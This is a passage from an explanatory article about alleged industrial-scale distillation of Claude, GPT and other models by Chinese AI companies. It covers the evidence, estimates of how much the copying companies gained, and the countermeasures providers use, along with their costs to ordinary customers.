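Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It describes this evidence but doesn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and in the same post it uses the findings to argue for US restrictions on chip exports.

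When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it considered Claude's answers valuable.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Grades provide feedback that ordinary samples don't, because a copier can request one for any text, including text the student has just written. This resembles access to an evaluator, but a grade measures how good the teacher considers an answer, which can be very different from the probability that the teacher would write it. Training on grades therefore transfers the teacher's judgement of quality but doesn't reproduce its distribution.

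Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. This text can be excellent training material, but Claude writes it after seeing the answer, so it doesn't follow the distribution of the hidden reasoning that led to the answer.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in the same month. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication.

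In September, an advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also name particular teacher and student models. For example, they say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

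Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the release dates. The advisory says that DeepSeek used 12 other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September of that year, so they can't have contributed to it. They may have contributed to later DeepSeek models, or the agencies may have combined several periods into one list.

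The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have computed every probability on its own machines. The advisory doesn't say whether Moonshot did.

### How much the students gained

These reports contain much more evidence of collection than of its effect. Anthropic gives the number of exchanges and their subjects, but doesn't measure how much any student improved. It says only that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and led to significantly shorter development times and lower costs. They infer this role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and their summary gives no figure for the time or money saved.

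The 16 million exchanges could supply only a tiny part of a large model's initial training data, but they could matter far more during fine-tuning. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. For fine-tuning, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to make its smaller R1 models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of it, though *s1* shows that even 1,000 well-chosen examples can have a visible effect.

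Directly measuring how much the collected answers improved a model would require training the same model twice, once with those answers and once with an equal amount of other good data. The accused companies could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the result. The DeepSeek and *s1* experiments show that such gains are possible, but not how large they were for Kimi K3 or MiniMax's M2.

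DeepSeek had already responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model would have included text written by AI. A model can therefore learn from a competitor's outputs even if nobody queried the competitor's service for that purpose, which makes it harder to attribute a similarity between two models to deliberate copying.

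### How providers have responded

Withholding probabilities and reasoning limits what each answer reveals, but the text remains useful for training, so providers also try to identify copiers. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect patterns of distillation, including coordinated activity across accounts and requests for written-out reasoning. It has tightened identity checks for some types of account and shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

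According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic uses a detector with Claude Fable 5 and sends requests that look like distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the detector flags 20% of a copier's requests, the copier collects a mixture of 80% Fable 5 and 20% Opus 4.8 answers. A student trained on these answers by maximum likelihood learns that mixture. This makes it a less exact copy of Fable 5, but how much worse it performs depends on the gap between the two teachers.

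As a related measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less from them. This serves a similar purpose to the altered pictures that protect image generators, but applies only to selected users.

Both measures can harm innocent customers. Wang and colleagues warn that a detector may flag ordinary requests, so that those users get noticeably worse answers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of other requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 from copiers and 999 from ordinary customers, so ordinary customers would receive about 92% of the altered or weaker answers.
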